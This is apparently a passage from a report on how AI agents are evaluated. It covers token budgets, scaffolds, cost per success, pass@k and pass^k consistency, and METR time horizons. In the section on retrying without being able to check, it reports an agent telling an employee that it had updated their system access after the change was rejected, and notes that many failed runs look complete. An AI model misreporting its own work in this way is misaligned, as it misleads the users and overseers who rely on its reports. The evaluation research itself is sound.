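| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
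| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from the upper end. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about evaluations run at the lower end, which on SWE-Bench Pro allows about a thirtieth as many tokens. FrontierMath is the only one of the five benchmarks for which the team reports the gain from raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens. That gain, 11.7 points, is a rough figure because the test used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so it amounts to between one and two problems.

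AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports larger numbers. It reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, though the academic exam stopped at 5 million. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but the 22% is almost certainly relative. The average FrontierMath score rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a gain of 11.7 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms, and the exam score rose by only 11.9 points over its whole range from 64,000 tokens upward.

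An agent that scores 50% with 1 million tokens would reach about 62% with 10 million if the software figure is also relative, or 75% if it is in percentage points. The relative reading seems more likely, but in either case a coding score from a 1-million-token run can be well below what the same agent could score with more tokens.

Readers often can't check what budget an agent had for a given score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources, including papers, model announcements and leaderboards, and found that 42 didn't report a token limit, 47 didn't report a time limit and 57 didn't report a step limit.

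Their records of how runs ended show how far a larger token budget could have raised a moderate score. When agents received feedback on their answers, they solved 65.8% of runs on TerminalBench and 68.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. The scores are similar, but 13.2% of all TerminalBench runs hit the token limit, compared with 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. More tokens alone could therefore have raised the TerminalBench score to at most 79% and the SWE-Bench Pro score to at most 69%. Nearly all failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent was repeating an answer. The benchmark's many faulty tasks could produce the same pattern, since a larger budget doesn't help when a test rejects correct work.

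A larger budget doesn't help every agent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that raising the limit to 5 million tokens gave the two models it tested almost no benefit. One of them often used up its budget without making progress. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason more gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Those models date from 2025, though, and reasoning more at each step isn't the same as being allowed to continue for longer.

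*BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, reports that performance rises with token use at first and then flattens or declines. This is only weak evidence that extra tokens stop helping, because agents use the most tokens on tasks they find hard, so long runs would fail more often even if every extra token helped. To measure the effect of a larger budget, evaluators have to run the same agent on the same tasks with a higher token limit.

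### Longer tasks run out of budget first

A token limit doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI combined 78 of its cybersecurity tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. For each task that some agent had solved, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used. The two rose together, roughly as a power law:

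$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens it needs by 1.6 to 2. AISI's rough estimate is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour of work, and billions for a week. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

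A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks while still allowing a full attempt at short ones. One AISI exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks, which an evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded as failures.

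The token budget has a large effect on an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. AISI estimated that at an 80% success rate, the best models' horizon on its cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One other recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because it is longer than any task the models attempted. The longest task in the set takes about 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI had earlier kept the 2.5-million-token limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. It seems safer to conclude that the horizon at 50 million tokens is several times longer than 2 hours, and possibly too long for these tasks to measure.

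The power law also suggests that tokens weren't the only constraint. If they were, 20 times the token budget should have let the agents complete tasks 20 to 70 times as long, but the horizon grew only about sevenfold. Even with the larger budget, the agents failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons.

Token budgets also affect how fast progress appears, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that trend were 60% steeper, time horizons would double about every 2.9 months, though the 60% and 4.7-month estimates cover different periods. Evaluators who keep the limit fixed to make scores comparable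 can miss part of the difference between old and new models.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Agents can also fail with plenty of tokens left because the scaffold suits the model or the task badly. To separate the two effects, evaluators have to run the same models in several scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with four models and four general-purpose scaffolds, giving each pair the same tasks and resource limits and repeating every task four times. These are the average scores of two of the models on two benchmarks:

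| Scaffold | MiniMax M3, coding | DeepSeek V4 Flash, coding | MiniMax M3, long planning | DeepSeek V4 Flash, long planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31.1 | 31.1 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| OpenCode | 62.8 | 32.2 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| Pi CLI | 52.2 | 35.6 | 12.7 | 29.0 |
| Codex CLI | 30.6 | 36.1 | 87.0 | 50.7 |

MiniMax M3 scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek on the coding tasks with OpenCode, but lower than DeepSeek with Codex CLI. On the planning tasks, MiniMax M3's score went from 12.7 in one scaffold to 87.0 in another. No scaffold was best for MiniMax M3 on both sets of tasks, because Codex CLI gave it its highest planning score and its lowest coding score.

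Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each run ended normally and left something the grader could assess. A crash or timeout suggests a problem with the scaffold or with how the model uses it. A normal ending with a wrong result suggests looking at the agent's planning, though the scaffold may still be the cause. On ClawMark, a set of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 with Codex CLI finished every run normally but scored 12, which someone who saw only those runs would probably have blamed on the model. With OpenCode, it scored 70, even though only 88% of runs ended normally.

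Costs differ between scaffolds too. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, and the accuracies were two percentage points apart. The leaderboard double-counted model calls, but even if this inflated only the larger figure, the gap would still be more than fourfold.

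Scaffolds made for one benchmark usually outscored the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, doing so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. A company that plans to use one agent for many kinds of work may therefore get worse performance than the specialized scaffolds' scores suggest.

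A wasteful scaffold also uses up a token budget faster. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments, Kimi K3 scored higher and cost less with OpenCode than with three scaffolds built to improve from past attempts. Those scaffolds call the model for every action and keep sending it old interactions or stored memories, so two agents with the same token limit may have very different numbers of tokens left for the task.

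Other evidence suggests that scaffolds matter little. METR (2026) usually measures time horizons with two scaffolds of its own. To check whether these held models back, it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding scaffolds that the models' developers make and tune for them. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat it in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 to 32 million tokens, also barely changed the time horizon.

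The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage, since companies design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to respond. METR also thinks better instructions could have moderately improved both scaffolds.

METR's result is compatible with the much larger differences that Zhang and colleagues found. METR measured one average over many tasks, where gains on some could cancel losses on others, as Codex CLI's gains and losses would for MiniMax M3. It also compared scaffolds that already suited their models, and early tests suggested that each model did better in its assigned METR scaffold than in the other METR scaffold. So replacing a good, well-matched scaffold with another may change an agent's score little, while a badly matched one can cut the score by more than half. A benchmark score from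 a single scaffold doesn't show how well that scaffold suits the model.

### Which budget is fair

A small budget may understate an agent's ability, but with a large enough budget an agent can reach almost any score. METR's July 2026 review of ability metrics cites the coding system AlphaCode, which solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with a thousand attempts, and over 30% with a million. No customer would pay for a million attempts at an ordinary task, and a person taking the same test would have a deadline.

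This is a good objection to reporting only the score at the largest budget, but it applies equally to reporting only the score at a small one. AISI and METR both favor looking at how the score changes with spending. If the score levels off at some reasonable budget, METR considers a single score sufficient. If it is still rising, readers need to see how it changes, because different readers care about different budgets. A company wants to know what an agent can do for the amount it plans to spend, while a government assessing risks may need to know what a well-funded group could achieve.

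A curve also shows the budget at which one agent would overtake another. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Suppose two agents follow this pattern. Agent A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains 3 points per doubling, while Agent B scores 30% with the same budget and gains 6 points per doubling. Tokens cost $1 per million, and for simplicity every run uses its whole budget.

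| Budget per run | Agent A's score | Agent B's score | A's cost per success | B's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40% | 30% | $2.50 | $3.33 |
| 4 million | 46% | 42% | $8.70 | $9.52 |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 32 million | 55% | 60% | $58.18 | $53.33 |

An evaluator who chose a budget of 10 million tokens would report a tie at 50%. Evaluators would recommend A if they chose a smaller budget and B if they chose a larger one, and each result would be accurate for the budget used.

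*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found such reversals among four fairly small models. The best model on each of three reasoning benchmarks changed as the limit rose from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The tests used written questions and tiny budgets, so they show that reversals happen but not how common they are among agents. In AISI's data on successive models, the newer ones mostly start ahead and then extend their lead. Reversals seem more likely between a cheap agent that gives up early and one that explores for longer.

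The last two columns of the table show the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. For a single task it has a simple derivation. If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $R$, independently of the others, an agent needs $1/R$ attempts on average, so

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{C}{R}$$

Failed runs can account for most of an agent's token use. In one pairing that Zhang and colleagues tested on coding tasks, the longest 5% of runs used about 83% of the tokens, and nearly all the tokens went to failed runs.

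AISI and Irregular suggest using the measure to choose a budget. On hard tasks, a small budget produces hardly any successes, so the cost per success is high. That cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have no chance of succeeding. A limit near the lowest point is economical. Larger budgets can still be affordable, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

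The method works less well on a benchmark with many easy tasks. In the table, successes cost least at 1 million tokens, where both agents do worst, because a small budget is enough only for tasks that are quick to solve. On such a benchmark, the cost of each additional success is a more useful measure. Going from 10 to 32 million tokens costs an extra $22 per run and gives Agent B ten more successes in every hundred runs, at $220 each. That is well worth the money if those tasks would take a person a day, but not if they would take ten minutes.

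The formula also assumes that another attempt might succeed and that someone can tell when it has. An agent that costs $10 per run and always solves the same half of the tasks averages $20 per success, but paying for more runs won't solve the other half.

The cost of human work is a natural standard for setting an agent's budget. Ord points out that in METR's data on software tasks, this cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the task, while each agent gains less and less from additional spending and eventually stops improving. An agent can therefore do better than a person when both have a small budget but worse when both have a large one. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the highest budget at which an agent still matches or beats a person given the same amount.

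## Average success and repeated success

A score of 50% means that an agent has an even chance of completing a task drawn at random from the benchmark. People often assume it has the same chance on every task, but its chance on a particular task could be anything from 0% to 100%, and evaluators can find out only by running that task several times. Whether another attempt is worthwhile therefore depends on how the agent's successes are spread across tasks.

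### pass@k and pass^k

If an agent runs the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers already used pass@k to test code generation when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service.

Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of success on task $i$, and assume that it stays the same from run to run and that the runs are independent. The chance of k failures in a row is then $(1-p_i)^k$, and the chance of k successes in a row is $p_i^k$. Averaged over $N$ tasks, this gives

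$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k$$

When k is 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

Evaluators don't know $p_i$, so they run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c_i$. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates for each task, which evaluators then average:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}_i = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}_i = \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

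The fraction on the right is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. For example, if an agent passes 4 of 8 runs, 6 of the 28 possible pairs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 21%. Squaring the observed 50% pass rate would give 25%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that squaring gives too high an estimate on average because it effectively allows a run to be paired with itself.

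Evaluators must calculate pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task, for each task before averaging. Raising an overall score of 50% to the fifth power gives about 3% for every agent with that score, but an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass^5 of 50%.

### Three agents that average 50%

| Agent | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
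| Always solves half the tasks, never the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, has an even chance on the rest | 50% | 66% | 34% |

Retrying does nothing for the agent in the top row and nearly doubles the success of the one in the middle row.

These two agents are the extremes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k is never lower than the average raised to the power k. It can't be higher than the average, because a run of successes is never more likely than a single success. Pass^5 must be between 77% and 95% when the average is 95%, but it can be anywhere from 3% to 50% when the average is 50%. The range for pass^5 is widest at an average of about 67%, so repeated success is most uncertain when scores are moderate.

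The bottom row is based on a real agent, GPT-5 (August 2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't give GPT-5's success rate on the mixed third, so the even chance in the table is an assumption.

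Whether an agent succeeds "every time" also depends on the number of runs. METR normally makes six runs per task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all six 53% of the time, and one with a 10% chance will fail all six just as often. So some of the tasks in GPT-5's "always" and "never" groups probably belong in the middle group.

### Which measure suits which use

pass@k suits work where someone can cheaply recognize a good answer. A programmer with thorough tests can request five patches and keep one that passes. A mathematician with a proof checker can do the same with proofs. In both cases the failed attempts cost only time and tokens.

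pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance with each customer, as Yao and colleagues note. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases and denies it in the other two. That could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims, even if three out of five is a respectable average.

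But pass^k can make an agent look worse than it is for some purposes. If 100 customers each bring a different request, an agent that always solves the same half and an agent with a 50% chance of solving each one will both fail about 50 of them, because the expected number of failures depends only on the average success rate. The consistent agent is still easier to manage because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, developers can debug and add safeguards for failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, which they can't do when the failures change from run to run.

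### Measurements of repeated success

In the original τ-bench tests, from June 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on an average run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It therefore solved some tasks almost every time and many others only sometimes. The flaw that lets a do-nothing agent pass affects few of the retail tasks.

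Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, because Yao and colleagues let its wording vary while using the least random setting for the agent. Long tasks also add variation, because early steps affect what the agent can do later. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, gives this as the reason for large differences between runs of the same model on the same task.

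The most detailed recent data come from Microsoft's Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on every task. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Average | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
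| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent. It got the same result 20 times in a row on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on four fifths of them. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra, so it is the better choice for someone who can check the results and retry. GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who needs the same task to work every time.

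Consistency on one benchmark doesn't necessarily carry over to another, though. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results for eight runs per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 44% on a single run but succeeded in all eight runs on only 13% of tasks, so it was fairly erratic on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69% to 44%. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar single-run scores of 29% and 28%, but Kimi K3 succeeded in all eight runs on 0% of tasks and Gemini on 18%.

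An agent that gets similar scores on repeated runs of a benchmark may still be inconsistent on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks five times and found that recorded passes often turned into failures and recorded failures into passes. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed all five times. These changes almost canceled out in the average, so evaluators have to compare the runs task by task to see them.

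Changes in individual task results between runs don't cancel out exactly, so the average also varies a little. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

### Whether consistency has kept pace with average scores

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each one five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out the airline tasks with known errors. Their measure of outcome consistency is

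$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2\hat{p}_i-1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of runs that passed on task $i$. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes exactly half the time. With enough runs, the three agents that average 50% would score 1, 0 and about 0.67.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both τ-bench and GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but a broader reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. That score also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own success.

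This is good evidence that higher averages don't automatically bring consistency, but the measure also counts an agent that fails every task as perfectly consistent. If an older model always failed a task and a new one solves it half the time, the new model scores as less consistent even though it is better at the task. pass^k doesn't have this problem, since it can't fall when an agent gets better at every task.

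By that standard, the Thinkingbox results look more encouraging. Claude Opus 5 has about twice the average score of Claude Opus 4.6 but passed more than three times as many tasks in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but passed 103 more tasks in all 20 runs. On *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra has the same average as GPT-5.6 Sol but did slightly worse on eight runs in a row. Consistency seems to have lagged behind average scores until mid-2026. Some of the latest models have since become much more consistent, but not on every kind of task.

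When pass@k is much higher than the average, the agent can already solve some tasks that it doesn't solve reliably, and further training may make it succeed more often. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on Thinkingbox-type tasks, and its average rose from 52% to 61%. Milletarì and Kundu found no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions in pass@5 or pass@20. The training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. They caution that pass@k doesn't predict what training will achieve or set a limit on it.

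### Retrying without being able to check

Some users can run an agent again but can't tell whether a result is right. For them, pass@k describes what they could get if they had a perfect way to check results.

Failed runs often look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs on Thinkingbox. In 67% of them, the agent made at least one change to the records, got no explicit error from its last tool call, and ended the conversation normally. Some agents also report success after an obvious error. In one run, an employee asked for more access to an internal system, and the software rejected the change because the employee already had a lower level of access. The agent still replied that it had updated the access.

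Suppose a user reruns a task until a result looks complete. Assume all successful runs look complete, and 67% of failed runs do too, independently of each other. For an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task, 100 runs produce 50 good results and about 34 bad ones that also look complete. The result the user accepts is right about 60% of the time, far below the 97% that five attempts and a perfect check would give. The figure is 53% for the agent modeled on METR's thirds, and it stays at 50% for the agent that never solves half the tasks. Retrying helps even less if an agent's failures on one task tend to look alike, which seems likely.

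Comparing several results can work better, but only if the agent makes different mistakes each time. When each run has a 50% chance of success, at least two of five runs will succeed 81% of the time. If no two wrong results match, any results that do match are correct. But if the agent always makes the same mistake, the most common of the five results is right only half the time. On a task the agent never solves, five identical wrong answers would look like strong confirmation.

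Some tasks also can't be repeated safely. Thinkingbox restores the original records before every run, but a company that reruns a refund request may pay the refund twice.

The user could instead ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this after each task and compared the answers with the outcomes. Newer models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate much better than older models' did. But an agent that averages 50% and reports 50% confidence after every run is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help the user decide which results to trust. On GAIA, the models' ability to give higher confidence to their successes than to their failures had stagnated or even declined.

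For tasks that come up repeatedly, it may be worth paying an expert to check one run. If that run succeeded, the chance that the next run on the same task will succeed is

$$\frac{\text{pass}^2}{\text{pass}^1}$$

This is 100% for the agent that always solves the same half, 83% for the one modeled on METR's thirds, and 50% for the one with an even chance on every task. On *FinancialAuditBench*, it is 87% for Claude Opus 5.5, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Kimi K3.

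## Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person

An agent that completes half of a set of week-long projects has achieved more than one that completes half of a set of five-minute chores, but both score 50%. To compare the two, evaluators need a scale of difficulty that works across benchmarks.

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to define an agent's time horizon, usually given as the length of task at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Benchmark designers could also rate each task by how many agents fail it, as exam designers do with questions. That puts tasks in order, but the scale has no natural unit.

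### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170: 66 that take a person no more than 30 seconds, 97 (mostly from a collection called HCAST) that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven eight-hour machine learning research tasks from another collection, RE-Bench. A three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to get a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster.

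METR then times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity on the tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, and they made over 800 attempts at the original set of tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.

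Each agent attempts every task several times. Some tasks are scored instead of marked pass or fail, and METR counts a run on these tasks as a success if its score reaches a threshold based on human performance. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. If $t$ is the length of a task, the agent's chance of success is

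$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The other number, $\beta$, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate $q$:

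$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the expression in brackets is one quarter. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and for the models Kwa and colleagues tested, it was four to six times shorter.

### One agent on tasks of different lengths

On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's August 2025 results for GPT-5: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. Putting them into the formula gives a $\beta$ of ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81, and these chances of success:

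| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours | 53% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The agent's overall score therefore depends on which tasks the designers chose. Here are three imaginary benchmarks made up of tasks from this table:

| Share of 15-minute tasks | Share of 2-hour tasks | Share of 8-hour tasks | GPT-5's score |
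|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 83% |
| One third | One third | One third | 55% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 29% |

GPT-5 would look strong on one benchmark, moderate on another and weak on a third, although its ability is the same. Designers also often choose tasks because current models fail them. Kwa and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered out questions that the best available models could answer. A low or moderate score soon after such a benchmark's release partly reflects this selection.

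Even when every task has the same length, agents with moderate scores can differ widely in ability. With GPT-5's value of $\beta$, an agent that scores 30% on two-hour tasks has a horizon of about 42 minutes. An agent that scores 70%, which this report also calls moderate, has a horizon of about 5 hours 40 minutes, or about eight times as long.

The 53% on two-hour tasks is also an average over tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. If a task's length alone determined a model's chance of passing it, and every run were independent, the model would pass all its runs on a task or fail all of them in about 60% of cases. In the data, this happened in 83%. So some two-hour tasks are easy for an agent and others nearly impossible, for reasons other than their length.

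### What a horizon of two hours doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

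A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all work that takes a person two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The people METR times are more like new hires or freelancers than experienced employees, because they have to learn the project first. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates fit the contractors' times better. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. An employer who takes "two hours" to mean two hours of an experienced employee's time could therefore greatly overestimate the agent.

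### How often people succeed

The people who were timed often failed too. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, compared with 236 of 249 (95%) on the tasks that take seconds. An agent that passes half of the longer tasks therefore succeeds about as often as a skilled person, even though its score may look low.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with people's actual success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50% or 80% threshold. By that standard, agents look closer to human level, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. METR has generally given these human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates, since people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

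METR's caution seems justified, because someone who gives up after three hours of contract work might have finished the same task at their own job. The 51% probably underestimates what skilled people can do. But people who treat the whole difference between an agent's moderate score and 100% as a gap between the agent and a human expert mistakenly assume that the expert would score 100%.

### How horizons have grown

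When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model it had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured several models again. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
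| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not measured | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The figures in the first three rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two measurements even though the model hadn't changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. If the slope of GPT-5's curve stayed the same, its predicted success on two-hour tasks would rise from 53% to 62%.

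To calculate the intervals, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task groups, tasks and runs from its data and fits the curve again each time. The intervals show how much the horizon might have differed with other tasks of the same kind. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set, so it comes from extending the curve far beyond the data. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

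METR published a major update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, and the update adds more open-ended tasks as well as tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones.

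The rate of growth is easier to measure than any single model's horizon. If the tasks in a set are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's changes less. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues, who found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, were more confident in the trend than in individual models' horizons. The tasks still affect the trend, and METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged the set.

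### A few points of score can double the horizon

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, December 2025) argues that the time horizon may add little to an ordinary percentage score. shash42 reproduced the exponential trend using only each model's overall score, the task lengths and a fixed slope, without knowing which tasks any model had passed.

A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that many different curves would produce the same trend. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, while models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. Task length doubles about 17 times between one second and 30 hours. If the tasks are spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of an agent's horizon adds about one seventeenth of the tasks, or 6 percentage points, to its score.

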